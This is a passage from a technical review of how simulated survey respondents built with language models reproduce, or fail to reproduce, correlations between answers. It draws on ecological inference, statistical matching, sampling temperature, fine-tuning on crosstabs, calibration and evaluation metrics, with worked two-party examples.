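*The Role of Confounders and Linearity in Ecological Inference* (Kuriwaki and McCartan, 2026) illustrates the same failure with the 1968 presidential election. In North Carolina, the segregationist candidate George Wallace won more votes in counties with larger Black populations. A line fitted to the county data would suggest that Black voters preferred him, but only 0.3% of the Black voters in a survey of the former Confederate states reported voting for him. White support for him was highest in counties where more Black people lived.

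#### King's method and its critics

In 1953 Otis Dudley Duncan and Beverly Davis, colleagues of Goodman's in Chicago, proposed calculating bounds on what individuals could have done. In one precinct that King and colleagues describe, 88% of adults were Black and 19% of adults voted. Black turnout must therefore have been between 7% and 21%, while white turnout could have been anything from 0% to 100%.

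King (1997), in *A Solution to the Ecological Inference Problem*, combined the bounds with Goodman's approach. The equation above confines each group's values of b and c to a line. King assumed that the true values for all groups form a single cluster, estimated the cluster's position from all the lines, and used that position to find the likely values on each line. This method rules out impossible estimates and gives estimates for each group and overall. King reported that it worked in practice, citing more than 16,000 comparisons with known individual-level answers. He also acknowledged in the preface that no method could be accurate every time, because the individual-level information was missing.

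Freedman, Klein and colleagues (1998), in *On “Solutions” to the Ecological Inference Problem*, tried the method on data with known answers and got results far from the truth. A much simpler "neighborhood model" did better. It assumes conditional independence with precincts as the groups, meaning that ethnicity makes no difference to how people vote within a precinct. If 100 of a precinct's 500 registered voters are Hispanic and a candidate gets 90 votes there, the model attributes 18 of them to Hispanic voters. King (1999), in *The Future of Ecological Inference Research*, welcomed the critique but objected that it misrepresented some matters. In *Rejoinder to King* (2009), the critics answered that his method works for some datasets and fails for others, and that his diagnostics cannot be used to distinguish them.

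Kuriwaki and McCartan support the critics on the main theoretical point. They show that King's basic model, like Goodman's regression, assumes that individual behaviour within a group is unrelated to the group's make-up. King's additions improve the estimates when this assumption holds but do not remove the bias when it fails. Researchers can weaken the assumption by controlling for other characteristics of the groups but cannot test it with group totals alone.

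In two of Kuriwaki and McCartan's own tests, estimates tended to overstate how closely two characteristics were linked. In North Carolina's voter records, 73.8% of Black voters and 19.5% of white voters were registered Democrats, a gap of 54 points. King's method, applied to precinct totals, put the gap at 72 points. The other test used anonymous ballot records from 2020 to count people who voted for one party for president and the other for the House of Representatives. This test is especially close to a survey because it concerns two choices by the same person. All the methods tended to underestimate such ticket splitting. In part of one Wisconsin district, 16% of Joe Biden's voters chose the Republican candidate for the House, but a line fitted to the precinct results gave 9%. The same line implied that 102% of Donald Trump's voters chose the Republican House candidate.

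This error occurs because voters split their tickets least in precincts where almost everyone supports their party, and these precincts also have the most influence on the fitted line. A builder who infers individuals' opinions from differences between groups may make the same error and create simulated people who follow their party more faithfully than real people do.

One alternative is to report a range. Jiang, King and colleagues (2020), in *Ecological Regression With Partial Identification*, derive bounds under weaker assumptions than earlier methods, and collected 8,430 datasets with known answers to study how well the bounds work. *Monotone Ecological Inference* (2025) notes that bounds without such assumptions are often wide, and narrows them by assuming whether associations are positive or negative. In the two-party example, assuming that the two answers are not negatively related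 within either party raises the minimum share saying yes to both from 35% to 39%. The correlation must then be at least 0.37, but could still be as high as 0.82.

### Statistical matching

Statistical matching, also called data fusion, deals with a problem even closer to the builder's. One survey might ask about abortion and another about immigration, with both recording age, sex and party. *Statistical Matching using Fractional Imputation* (2015) describes the problem this creates: the researcher wants to analyse two variables together, but neither survey measured both. A common method is to match each person in one survey with a similar person in the other and copy over the missing answer.

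This usually means assuming conditional independence. If p_g and q_g are the shares saying yes to each question in group g, the estimated share saying yes to both is

Σ P(g) · p_g · q_g, summed over all groups.

According to *Data Fusion for Joining Income and Consumption Information* (2020), the economist Christopher Sims first pointed out in 1972 that matching involves this assumption, often implicitly. *Statistical Matching via Schrödinger Bridge beyond Conditional Independence* (Koo, Lim and Sohn, 2026) explains that, under this assumption, the copied answer cannot improve predictions of the other answer once the shared traits are known. In the example, knowing a person's view on immigration would not help predict their view on abortion if their age, sex and party were already known.

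Having a language model answer each question separately from the same persona also assumes that the answers are conditionally independent, given the persona instead of the shared traits. Adding traits that affect both answers to the persona can help, because each one moves some of the covariance from within cells to between them. But the assumption holds only if the persona includes everything that links the two answers, which can't be checked with the separate surveys.

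*Categorical Data Fusion Using Auxiliary Information* (2015) shows how uncertain the combination of two answers can remain after conditioning on demographic traits. Its authors split the 3,567 complete responses to a survey by the publisher HarperCollins into two halves, then deleted the question about owning an e-book reader from one and the question about weekly reading hours from the other. Even when each question's crosstab with demographic traits was known, the share of people giving each combination of answers could vary by 16 to 17 percentage points. To narrow this range, the authors propose adding "glue", a small sample of people who answer both questions.

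Wu and Xiao (2026), in *Can Model Answer Probabilities Represent Survey Populations*, test an estimate based on conditional independence against a 2019 Pew survey. Among 3,360 respondents, 28.0% had both credit-card debt and a car loan. The separate shares for each debt are consistent with anything from 0% to 40.6% having both. Assuming that the debts were unrelated among people with investments, and also among people without them, gives an estimate of 21.2%.

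### Maximum entropy and iterative proportional fitting

Conditional independence also follows from the more general principle of choosing the joint distribution with the greatest entropy among those that fit the known figures. Entropy measures how evenly people are spread over the possible combinations of answers, and equals −Σ p log₂ p, where p is the share of people with each combination. With known shares of 60% and 50%, entropy is greatest, at 1.97 bits, when the answers are independent and 30% of people say yes to both. The true population in the two-party example, where 42% say yes to both, has an entropy of 1.79 bits. If the known figures include the crosstab by party, maximum entropy gives conditional independence within parties.

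The maximum-entropy principle is attractive because it adds no association between opinions that the data do not require. But two opinions may still be related when the data do not report an association between them. When opinions on related subjects are associated within groups, the maximum-entropy population will understate the strength of that association.

Iterative proportional fitting repeatedly rescales a table of answer combinations, perhaps from an older survey, until it has the required shares. Suppose 40% of people in the starting table say yes to both questions, 10% only to the first, 10% only to the second and 40% to neither, and the required shares are again 60% and 50%. The first step multiplies the cells of people who say yes to the first question by 1.2 and the others by 0.8. This brings the first share to 60% but raises the second from 50% to 56%, so the next step rescales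 the cells according to the second question. That slightly changes the first share, and the steps repeat until both are right.

The final result depends heavily on the starting table.

| Starting table (both, only first, only second, neither) | Odds ratio | Yes to both after fitting | Correlation after fitting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40%, 10%, 10%, 40% | 16 | 44% | +0.58 |
| 25%, 25%, 25%, 25% | 1 | 30% | 0 |
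| 10%, 40%, 40%, 10% | 1/16 | 16% | −0.58 |

All three fitted tables have shares of exactly 60% and 50%. The odds ratio is the product of the shares for "both" and "neither" divided by the product of the other two, and it equals 1 when the answers are independent. Rescaling doesn't change the odds ratio, so the association between the answers comes entirely from the starting table.

The same is true of a builder who calibrates a simulated population by reweighting complete respondents. Huang and colleagues, who use this step to combine two trained language models, prove that it preserves the odds ratio between any two answers among people who give the same answers to all the other questions. They also show what the adjustment gains. Let T be the human joint distribution, P the simulated one and Q the reweighted one. If the target shares are correct and every human combination also occurs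 in the simulation, then

KL(T‖P) = KL(T‖Q) + KL(Q‖P),

where KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one distribution is from another. Since no term can be negative, reweighting never takes the population further from the human one by this measure. The error that remains, KL(T‖Q), lies entirely in how answers combine.

Changing individual answers until the shares match is riskier. In the first starting table, a builder could change a random fifth of the "no" answers to the first question to "yes". The shares would again be 60% and 50%, but the odds ratio would fall from 16 to 9.3.

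### The case for language models

None of these methods uses the content of the questions. Given the same percentages, conditional independence treats abortion and gun control as it treats abortion and car ownership. A language model might do better, because its training text contains information that survey tables lack. In essays, interviews and online posts, one author often expresses opinions on several subjects, so the text is a little like a set of linked responses. A model trained on it could learn which opinions tend to occur together and pick a plausible joint distribution from those the shares allow. The builder could then correct the shares by reweighting and keep the model's associations.

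This is the strongest argument for using a language model here, and it is consistent with the bounds, which show only that the answer shares cannot supply the missing information. But people who write about politics are not typical of the public. Their opinions may be more closely connected, as those of Converse's congressional candidates were, so a model that learns from their writing could learn real connections between opinions and still make them too strong.

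Wu and Xiao tested this with Jev, a commercial model from TypeSafe that returns a probability for each answer option. They gave it a person's answer to one question and asked for the probabilities of the answers to another. For two pairs of questions about household finances and two about America in 2050, these probabilities did better on average than a version with the same answer shares but no association between the answers. Jev therefore had some information about which answers go together.

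Jev's predictions were less reliable on the strength of the associations. The odds ratio between views on whether the economic system is fair and views on labour unions was 2.78 among real respondents and 2.70 in Jev's predictions. For economic fairness and corporate profits, the predicted association was too strong, with an odds ratio of 9.90 compared with 6.68 among real respondents. For expectations about race relations and public education in 2050, it was too weak, at 2.58 compared with 7.50.

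Jev's probabilities also did not fit a single joint distribution. If they had, the order in which a respondent's answers were generated would not have changed the population. Wu and Xiao reversed the order of two answers in each of two sets of three questions. To make the populations from the two orders match, 11.9% of people would need a different combination of answers for one set of questions, and 8.8% for the other. For each set, at least one of the two populations must therefore differ from the real one by at least half that share. A builder can run this check without human data, but it does not show which order is better.

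Using its own earlier answers to generate later ones, Jev implied a 16.1% overlap between credit-card debt and car loans. This is within the bounds of 0% and 40.6%, but the true overlap is 28.0%, and assuming conditional independence gives a closer estimate of 21.2%. The comparison is uneven because Wu and Xiao calculated the 21.2% from the real shares of investors and non-investors with each debt, which Jev did not have.

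## Generating the simulated respondents

Many joint distributions fit the same toplines and crosstabs, so a simulated population's joint distribution depends on how its builder generates the answers. Under each method, associations between answers can arise only in certain ways, which the builder can work out before generating any respondents.

### Demographic personas asked one question at a time

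When the builder asks each question in a fresh prompt, the answers are independent for a given persona. With personas as the groups, the within-group term in the law of total covariance is then zero, which leaves

Cov(X, Y) = Cov(E[X | persona], E[Y | persona]).

All correlation between answers comes from differences between personas. If the model makes older personas more favourable to two policies, answers about those policies will correlate positively. Any correlation between answers will be due to chance if everyone has the same persona.

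Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė (2026), in *Probable but Not Valid*, tested 14 "decision models". Like Jev, these models return a probability for each point on a rating scale instead of text. The human data came from 263 Lithuanian employees who answered 68 questions about their work and about change in their organisations. The models received profiles of 100 of these employees, each with eleven fields such as age, education and position. When the researchers left out the profiles and sampled answers from the models' probabilities, the correlations between questions disappeared.

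Putting many questions into one request does not help if the model returns a separate set of probabilities for each. When Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė split the 68 questions across three requests, one decision model, Tev1 4B, gave the same rounded answer in 98% of cases, so its answer to one question depended little on which other questions were in the request.

Even a model that gets every persona's answer shares right can understate the correlations between answers. In the two-party example, drawing each answer separately from the real shares in each party gave a correlation of 0.37 instead of 0.49. Bang and colleagues built a sampler of this kind, without a language model, for three American surveys. Its average correlation between questions on different subjects was 45% to 66% of the average among human respondents. These percentages overstate how much of the real association the sampler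 reproduced, because Bang and colleagues averaged absolute values, so chance correlations did not cancel out. A version that ignored party, and therefore had no real associations, still reached 16% to 40%.

A language model can also produce too much correlation this way if it exaggerates the differences between personas. How much it does this depends partly on a step that many builders treat as a technical detail.

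### Turning probabilities into answers

A builder can draw each answer at random using the model's probabilities, take the most probable option, or round the average score implied by the probabilities. Suppose that personas in the two-party example state only a party, and that the model's probabilities equal the real shares in each party. Taking the most probable option makes everyone in party A say yes to both questions and everyone in party B say no to both. Half the personas then say yes to each question, and the correlation between the two answers is 1.0, compared with 0.37 for random draws.

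The attenuation formula explains the difference. Drawing at random adds errors to the answers that are unrelated across questions. A question's reliability is the variance between personas divided by the total variance, which is 0.09/0.24 = 0.375 for the first question and 0.09/0.25 = 0.36 for the second. The parties' average answers have a correlation of 1, so the observed correlation is 1 × √(0.375 × 0.36) = 0.37. Taking the most probable option removes the error and raises both reliabilities to 1.

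Temperature covers the range in between. At temperature T, the model raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to sum to one.

| Temperature | Yes to first | Yes to second | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 57% | 50% | 0.12 |
| 1 | 60% | 50% | 0.37 |
| 0.5 | 57% | 50% | 0.74 |
| Near 0 | 50% | 50% | 1.00 |

Temperatures of 0.5 and 2 give the same answer shares to the nearest percentage point, but the correlation at one temperature is six times that at the other. A builder who chooses the temperature by comparing answer shares could pick either.

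With two options, the rounded average is the same as the most probable answer, but on longer scales the two can differ. If a model puts half its probability on 1 and half on 5, the rounded average is 3, an answer it gave no probability. Averages also tend to fall near the middle of the scale, which reduces the spread of answers. In Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė's study, the typical standard deviation of rounded answers was between 24% and 59% of the human figure, depending on the model.

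They applied all three procedures to the same probabilities. The table shows three of their models and a regression, fitted to the other 163 employees, that predicted each answer from the employee's profile. "Shares" is one minus the average Jensen–Shannon divergence, a measure of how much two distributions differ, so 1 is a perfect match. "Pattern" is the correlation between the entries of the simulated and human correlation matrices.

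| Source of probabilities | Shares: rounded average | Shares: most probable | Shares: random draw | Pattern: rounded average | Pattern: most probable | Pattern: random draw |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jev 1.13 | 0.77 | 0.78 | 0.91 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.35 |
| Mercury Decide | 0.78 | 0.79 | 0.91 | 0.53 | 0.48 | 0.46 |
| Clef | 0.69 | 0.75 | 0.95 | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.13 |
| Profile regression | 0.64 | 0.74 | 0.99 | 0.23 | 0.14 | 0.03 |

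Drawing at random gave better shares but a worse pattern than rounding for all 14 models, and it cut the pattern score by more than half for seven of them. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė therefore recommend choosing the procedure before scoring, because a builder who chooses it afterwards can decide which property of the sample to give up.

The pattern score does not measure the strength of the correlations, because doubling every correlation would leave it unchanged. It can also be high when the dependence between answers is too simple. Before rounding, a single dimension accounted for 52% to 85% of the variation in the models' average scores, compared with 28% in the employees' answers. The profiles moved nearly all of a respondent's answers up or down together.

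Bang and colleagues show how temperature affects reliability. They gave the model, Qwen3.8-27B, personas with six traits (age, gender, race, education, party and ideology) and corrected its answers to match the real shares in each party. The first two columns of the table are ratios to the human value, and the third is the overall distance between the simulated and human correlation matrices. "Sharpening" means using a very low temperature, here 0.05.

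| Qwen personas, survey of five policy subjects | Correlation across subjects | Test-retest reliability | Correlation error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original probabilities | 1.21 | 0.52 | 1.65 |
| Higher temperature | 0.86 | 0.34 | 1.48 |
| Sharpening | 1.66 | 0.94 | 2.54 |
| A second human sample | 1.06 | 1.00 | 1.10 |

Raising the temperature reduced the correlation error, but only by making respondents about a third as reliable as real people. Sharpening nearly restored their reliability and showed that their underlying views were far too closely connected. Raising the temperature made little difference on a second model, Gemma 4, because it already put most of its probability on one option.

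Ahnert and colleagues also compared taking each model's most probable answer with sampling an answer at the model's default temperature, and found no clear pattern in accuracy. They scored each question on its own, so they could not have detected an effect on correlations between answers.

### Keeping earlier answers in the prompt

A model can link a respondent's answers directly if it sees the earlier ones before giving the next. The builder can ask questions in turn and keep the whole exchange in the prompt, or ask for all the answers in one call, in which case each answer becomes part of the text from which the model predicts the next one. By the chain rule of probability,

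P(y₁, …, yₘ | persona) = P(y₁ | persona) · P(y₂ | persona, y₁) · … · P(yₘ | persona, y₁, …, yₘ₋₁).

Any joint distribution can take this form, so the method can reproduce any association if the model has the right conditional probabilities. In the two-party example, a member of party A who has said yes to the first question should say yes to the second 82% of the time, and one who has said no should do so 60% of the time. For party B, the figures are 33% and 14%. None of these four probabilities appears in the crosstab, so the model has to infer them from its training text.

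GPT-6 Luna allows a rare comparison of the two approaches because OpenAI offers it both as an ordinary text generator and as a decision model. On the Lithuanian survey, its pattern score was 0.57 when it wrote all 68 answers in one text and 0.34 when it returned separate probabilities that the researchers rounded. The average correlation between questions was almost the same (0.24 and 0.23, compared with 0.22 among all the employees). Writing the answers in sequence therefore seems to have made the pattern of correlations more accurate without making them stronger overall. But the two runs also differed in profile language and sampling settings, and Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė could not confirm that both services used the same underlying model.

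Earlier answers can also make a respondent's views too closely related. *Plausible but Not Valid* (Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė, 2026), an earlier audit of 37 text-generating models on the same survey, suggests two reasons. The model may reduce a detailed persona to one trait, such as being hardworking, and answer every question accordingly. Or it may choose a point on the scale early and reuse it for similarly worded questions.

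If either explanation is right, splitting the questionnaire should weaken the correlations. The audit compared using one call with using three and twelve, across five models and 30 respondents. Scores on the survey's scales shifted by an average of 0.24 to 0.35 standard deviations with three calls, and by as much as 1.26 for one model with twelve. But the audit compared only the level of the scores, so we can't tell whether the correlations fell. Bang and colleagues had GPT-6.1 Sol answer all the questions for each persona in one call, and its correlations across subjects were 4.65 times the human figure. Qwen and Gemma, which answered one question at a time, had ratios of 1.73 and 2.80 on the same survey. The models differ, though, so the single call may not be the cause.

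Using earlier answers also makes the shares harder to control, because an error in one share spreads to later questions. Suppose the model gets all four conditional probabilities right but makes only 70% of party A say yes to the first question, instead of 90%. The share of party A saying yes to the second question falls from 80% to 76%. Huang and colleagues found that, in 11 of 12 comparisons, models tuned to answer in sequence matched individual shares less well than models tuned on separate questions.

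### Tuning on group answer shares

A builder who has crosstabs for many past questions can use them to train the model. Two teams did this independently in early 2025, one with countries as the groups and the other with groups of Americans. Both started from open-weight models and used LoRA, a technique that trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. They also used the same loss, the quantity that training reduces:

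loss = average over questions q and groups g of KL(p(answer | q, g) ‖ p_model(answer | q, g)),

where p is the distribution of answers in the survey and p_model contains the model's probabilities for the option labels. The loss is zero when the model's probabilities equal the survey's shares for every question and group.

#### Countries

In *Specializing Large Language Models to Simulate Survey Response Distributions for Global Populations*, Cao, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained seven models on the World Values Survey, which interviewed more than 80,000 people between 2017 and 2022. They used 150 questions in 46 countries for training and held out other countries and questions for testing. Training raised Llama 3 8B Instruct's average similarity to the real shares (again one minus the Jensen–Shannon divergence) from 0.61 to 0.82. The trained model scored 0.88 to 0.89 on training questions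 in new countries, but only about 0.78 on new questions. On a Pew survey it had not seen, similarity also rose, from about 0.62 to 0.76.

Most of this improvement had little to do with the country. When Cao and colleagues replaced the country in each prompt with a random one, the tuned model still scored 0.79, so about four-fifths of the gain remained. The model had mainly learned how people in general distribute their answers. The answers from all the models, tuned or not, also varied less from country to country than the real shares did. In a simulated population, this also weakens the correlations between answers, because when answers are drawn separately, differences between groups are the only source of correlation.

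The order of the options mattered about as much as the country. Shuffling them lowered the tuned model's average score to 0.78. Untuned models can be far more sensitive to such changes. Ahnert and colleagues reversed or relabelled the options and scored the agreement of large models' answers, with 1 as perfect agreement. The score was 0.74 when they forced the model to choose from a list, but only 0.27 when they read the answers from the probabilities of the first token. Partly for this reason, they advise against relying on token probabilities, though they did not test models trained to make those probabilities match survey shares.

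#### Groups within one country

Suh, Jahanparast and colleagues (2025), in *Language Model Fine-Tuning on Scaled Survey Data*, compiled SubPOP, a dataset of 3,362 questions with about 70,000 sets of answer shares, each for one group on one question. The 3,229 training questions come from Pew's American Trends Panel and have answer shares for 22 groups, such as Republicans or people living in the South. The other 133 come from the General Social Survey. The researchers used these only for testing, along with about 500 Pew questions from surveys outside the training data.

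Error here is the Wasserstein distance, the average distance that answers would have to move along the scale to turn the predicted distribution into the real one. On the Pew questions, the best prompt for Llama 3 70B had an error of 0.138, and tuning reduced it to 0.094. On the General Social Survey, tuning reduced the error from 0.160 to 0.096. Samples of real people had much lower errors, 0.031 on the Pew questions and 0.033 on the General Social Survey.

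Tuning also helped with groups that were not in the training data. For Llama 2 7B, a smaller model, it closed 47% of the gap between prompting and the human reference for the 22 training groups, and 45% for age groups, which were not among them. The model also learned to distinguish between groups. Among real people, groups with similar education give similar answers. Changing the education level in the prompt did not reproduce this pattern before tuning, but it did afterward, even though the training data covered only two of the six levels.

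More data should improve the shares further. A quarter of SubPOP produced about three-quarters of the improvement, and Suh and colleagues estimate that 25 times as much data would reduce the error of another model, Mistral 7B, from 0.096 to 0.07. Their method needs no individual-level responses, which they present as an advantage, so anyone with access to published crosstabs could use it.

#### Why the loss cannot detect missing associations

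The loss above contains only the shares p(answer | q, g), one question at a time. Every model therefore has the same loss on any two populations with the same shares in every group. In the two-party example, populations with overall correlations from 0.20 to 0.82 have the same crosstab, so training cannot favour the true 0.49 over any other value in that range. Adding more questions or groups of the same kind does not change this.

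Linked responses do not help either if the builder trains on each answer separately. Huang and colleagues tuned one of their models on individual respondents' answers, with the respondent's background and a single question in each training example. The expected loss is then the entropy of the human answers plus the same kind of KL term as before, so it still depends only on how people with a given background answer each question, not on how one person's answers to different questions are related.

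It is possible to calculate exactly how much error this leaves. Let T be the joint distribution of answers in one group, with shares T₁, …, Tₘ for the m questions. Suppose that the simulation draws each answer separately from the model's probabilities Q₁, …, Qₘ. The ratio of the true probability of a set of answers to its simulated probability is

T / (Q₁ · … · Qₘ) = T / (T₁ · … · Tₘ) × (T₁/Q₁) · … · (Tₘ/Qₘ).

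Taking logarithms and averaging over the real population gives

KL(T ‖ Q₁ × … × Qₘ) = KL(T ‖ T₁ × … × Tₘ) + Σ KL(Tⱼ ‖ Qⱼ).

Training reduces only the sum at the end. The term before it is the total correlation, Σ H(Tⱼ) − H(T), where H is entropy. It does not contain the model's probabilities, so all of it remains when the loss reaches zero.

In the two-party example, the total correlation is 0.017 bits within party A and 0.032 bits within party B, an average of 0.025. If the builder ignored party and drew from the overall shares, the remaining error would be 0.18 bits, the difference between the entropies of 1.97 and 1.79 calculated earlier. The crosstab removes most of it here because the invented parties disagree so sharply. With more questions, the total correlation grows, because each new question adds the information that the previous answers give about it:

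total correlation = Σ I(Yⱼ; Y₁, …, Yⱼ₋₁), summed over j = 2, …, m,

where I is mutual information, the reduction in uncertainty about one answer from knowing the others.

A tuned model might still produce realistic associations between answers if the builder kept each simulated respondent's earlier answers in the prompt. Those associations would come from the model's original training or from a side effect of tuning, since the tuning loss does not measure them. When Huang and colleagues drew each answer separately from tuned models, the simulated respondents had large errors in Cronbach's alpha. Training on complete questionnaires, with each respondent's earlier answers in the prompt, makes the loss depend on the joint distribution, but it requires each person's answers to be linked across questions.

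### Calibrating the answers

Quantile mapping calibrates simulated answers by replacing each one with the real answer of the same rank. Monotone transport does the same for whole distributions, splitting groups of identical answers where necessary.

Suppose that 20% of simulated respondents disagree with a statement, 60% are neutral and 20% agree, while the real shares are 40%, 30% and 30%. Under the north-west-corner rule, the builder fills the real categories in order, starting from the lowest. All the simulated disagreement stays as it is, and 20 points of the neutral group move to disagreement. Of the other 40 neutral points, 30 stay neutral and 10 move to agreement. All the simulated agreement stays as it is. A simulated neutral answer therefore becomes disagreement with probability 1/3, stays neutral with probability 1/2 and becomes agreement with probability 1/6. Bang and colleagues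 apply the resulting probabilities to every persona's distribution, separately for each question.

The procedure matches the target shares and preserves the order of personas on each question. If one persona was more inclined to agree than another, it will not become less inclined than the other. This helps when the model has ranked people well, but it also preserves associations that are too strong.

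In the two-party example, taking the most probable answers gave shares of 50% and 50%. To reach the correct 60% on the first question, the map changes a random fifth of the "no" answers to "yes". All of these belong to party B. Everyone in party A still says yes to both questions, so 50% of the population does, and the correlation is

(0.50 − 0.60 × 0.50) / 0.245 = 0.82.

Both shares are now exactly right, but the correlation is the highest that those shares allow, compared with a true value of 0.49.

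Calibrating within each party overcorrects. In party A, the map changes a tenth of the "yes" answers on the first question and, independently, a fifth of those on the second. In party B, it changes some "no" answers in the same way. The answers are then unrelated within each party, and the overall correlation returns to 0.37.

Real personas include more than party affiliation, so calibrating within parties can also leave answers too strongly correlated. On Bang and colleagues' survey of five policy subjects, correlations across subjects fell as the calibration became more detailed, but Gemma's were still about twice those of real people.

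| Correlation across subjects, relative to human respondents | Qwen | Gemma |
|---|---|---|
| No calibration | 1.73 | 2.80 |
| Calibration to toplines | 1.54 | 2.43 |
| Calibration to party crosstabs | 1.21 | 2.03 |

Part of the decline comes from noise. When the map splits a group of identical answers, it does so at random, so respondents are less consistent if asked again. After calibration to party crosstabs, 16 of the 36 combinations of six persona types, three surveys and two models could not reach 90% of human reliability, however much the researchers sharpened the original probabilities.

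Reweighting avoids this problem because it doesn't change any respondent's answers, but it works only if the needed combinations of answers are already present. In the population of most probable answers, everyone says yes to both questions or no to both, so the two shares are equal under any weights and cannot be 60% and 50%. Huang and colleagues reduce the risk of missing combinations by generating 16 complete sets of answers per respondent. If the pool still cannot produce the target shares, they use the closest shares it can produce.

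Reweighting does not correct wrong associations, either. Bang and colleagues' demographic personas on Qwen had a correlation error of 1.67 with reweighting and 1.65 without it.

The last column of the table below gives the correlation each method produces in the two-party example, assuming that personas specify only a party and that the model has learned the real shares in each party.

| Construction | Data needed | Source of dependence between answers | Correlation (true value 0.49) |
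|---|---|---|---|
| Personas asked one question at a time, random draws | Mix of backgrounds in the population | Differences between personas, weakened by noise | 0.37 |
| Personas asked one question at a time, most probable answer | Mix of backgrounds in the population | Differences between personas, exaggerated by the removal of noise | 1.00 |
| All questions in one call, or earlier answers in the prompt | Mix of backgrounds in the population | Differences between personas and associations learned from training text | Depends on the model |
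| Tuning on group answer shares, random draws | Crosstabs for many questions | Differences between groups | 0.37 |
| Tuning on complete questionnaires | Linked responses | Differences between personas and associations learned from real respondents | Depends on the training |
| Monotone transport to toplines, after taking the most probable answer | Topline | The uncalibrated answers | 0.82 |
| Monotone transport to party crosstabs, after taking the most probable answer | Crosstab by party | Differences between parties, and any differences between personas within a party | 0.37 |
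| Reweighting complete respondents | Topline or crosstabs | The unweighted respondents | Depends on the unweighted respondents |

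## Choosing scores and reference points

The score used to compare a simulated population with real people determines which errors the comparison can reveal. Several common scores are nearly perfect for populations whose members hold random combinations of opinions.

### Scoring one question at a time

Most evaluations compare the simulated and real answer shares for each question and average the differences. Total variation, for instance, is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two sets of shares. It ignores the order of the answer options, while the Wasserstein distance takes it into account. Both are zero whenever the shares match, even if simulated respondents combine answers across questions differently from real ones.

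An estimate can also be accurate for a whole population but far off for some groups within it. Wu and Xiao used Jev to estimate the share of respondents to a 2017 survey who saw men and women as similar in workplace abilities. Jev's estimate was 61%, and the real figure was 63%. Among respondents who described themselves as having traditional values, it predicted 16% for men and 20% for women, but the survey figures were 56% and 62%.

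A model can match a population's answer shares well without simulating respondents. *Marginal Fidelity Does Not Establish User Simulation in Demographic Synthetic Survey Panels* (2026) compares two methods using the same model: simulating panels of personas with four demographic traits each, and directly asking the model how common each answer is in the population. The direct query had an error score of 6.27, about half the panels' 12.39, and did better in all nine matched comparisons.

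Other evaluations check whether each simulated respondent gives the same answers as the real person whose background it received. This favors simulations that always choose the most probable answer, even when doing so distorts the correlation between answers. In the two-party example, giving everyone their party's most probable answer matches 80% of real answers to each question. Drawing answers at random from the real shares in each party matches only 70% for one question and 68% for the other. But the first method produces a correlation of 1.00 between the two questions, which is further from the true value of 0.49 than the 0.37 produced by random draws.

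Accuracy figures are also hard to interpret without a baseline. In *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors*, twins built from detailed data about a person had an average accuracy of 0.748. Personas with only the person's demographic traits scored 0.746, and random answers scored 0.629. *Item-Mean Surrogates* (2026) uses a more demanding baseline, which predicts the average human answer to each question for every participant. This baseline uses information about how people answer in general, but none about any individual.

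### Scoring correlations and combinations

Pattern correlation, the correlation between the entries of the simulated and human correlation matrices, shows whether the questions most closely related among real people are also the most closely related in the simulation. Root mean square error (RMSE) measures the typical difference between matching entries:

RMSE = √(Σ(simulated correlation − human correlation)² / number of pairs).

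Bang and colleagues report the Frobenius error, which is not divided by the number of question pairs and therefore grows with the length of the survey. Their survey has 14 questions on five policy subjects, which form 91 pairs. Qwen's demographic personas have a Frobenius error of 1.65, equivalent to an RMSE of 0.17, and a second human sample has an error of 1.10, equivalent to 0.12. A builder has to convert Frobenius errors to RMSE before comparing surveys of different lengths.

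Total variation can also compare whole combinations of answers. It then gives the smallest share of people who would have to change at least one answer to make the two populations match.

These scores can disagree sharply. Suppose half of real people say yes to each of three questions, and the three pairs of answers have correlations of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3. Suppose also that 20% say yes to all three questions and 20% say no to all three. The table shows the scores of four simulated populations. In the first three, equal numbers of people say yes to all three questions and no to all three.

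| Simulated population | Error in answer shares | Pattern correlation | RMSE | Total variation over combinations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every correlation doubled | 0 | 1.00 | 0.22 | 15% |
| No correlations | 0 | Undefined | 0.22 | 15% |
| Strongest and weakest correlations exchanged | 0 | −1.00 | 0.16 | 10% |
| Correct correlations, but 25% say yes to everything and 15% say no to everything | 0 | 1.00 | 0 | 20% |

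RMSE detects doubled correlations, which pattern correlation misses. But a population with no correlations gets the same RMSE as one with doubled correlations, and a population whose strongest and weakest correlations are swapped gets a lower, and therefore better, RMSE. A builder therefore needs both measures. Neither detects an error in the number of people who hold a particular combination of three opinions.

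Adding noise to answers that are too closely related also lowers RMSE, so a builder should report reliability alongside it.

*The Illusion of Debiasing* (2026) adds a simpler score, sign agreement, the share of pairs whose correlations have the same sign in both populations. Three of the four populations above would score 100%, so it is too coarse to use alone. It does detect reversed associations, like those Converse found between congressional candidates and the public.

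### Persona prompting against OpinionGPT

In *Beyond Marginal Distributions*, Williams, Weeber and colleagues (2026) used pattern correlation and RMSE to compare two ways of making a model answer like a particular group. The comparison covered 193 questions from the World Values Survey and ten groups: men, women, liberals, conservatives, Germans, Americans, Latin Americans, people from the Middle East, people over 30, and "old people" (born in or before 1980).

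In one method, the researchers instructed Phi-3 Mini, a small language model, to answer as a member of the group. In the other, they used OpinionGPT, a version of the same model with a separate set of added weights for each group. They drew 500 answers per group and question with each method. They reversed the order of the options in half of the prompts, because reversal alone shifted the average answer by about a fifth of the scale.

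OpinionGPT's developers had trained each set of weights on text from a Reddit community associated with the group, such as r/AskAGerman. They did not train on survey answers, so this study does not test tuning on answer shares. Any improvement in the shares came from imitating what members of each group write.

OpinionGPT matched the human answer shares better than persona prompting did, with an average distance of 0.198 compared with 0.219, on a scale from 0 to 1. Its answers were also more varied. It gave the same answer in every valid response for 25 of the 1,930 combinations of group and question, compared with 98 for persona prompting.

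The correlations gave a different ranking. Williams and colleagues left out 18 questions whose options have no order, then calculated correlations between the remaining questions and between 12 broad topics.

| | Pattern, questions | RMSE, questions | Pattern, topics | RMSE, topics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpinionGPT | 0.090 | 0.638 | −0.018 | 0.718 |
| Persona prompting | 0.158 | 0.679 | 0.240 | 0.676 |
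| Human group averages, shuffled | −0.004 | 0.849 | 0.001 | 0.914 |
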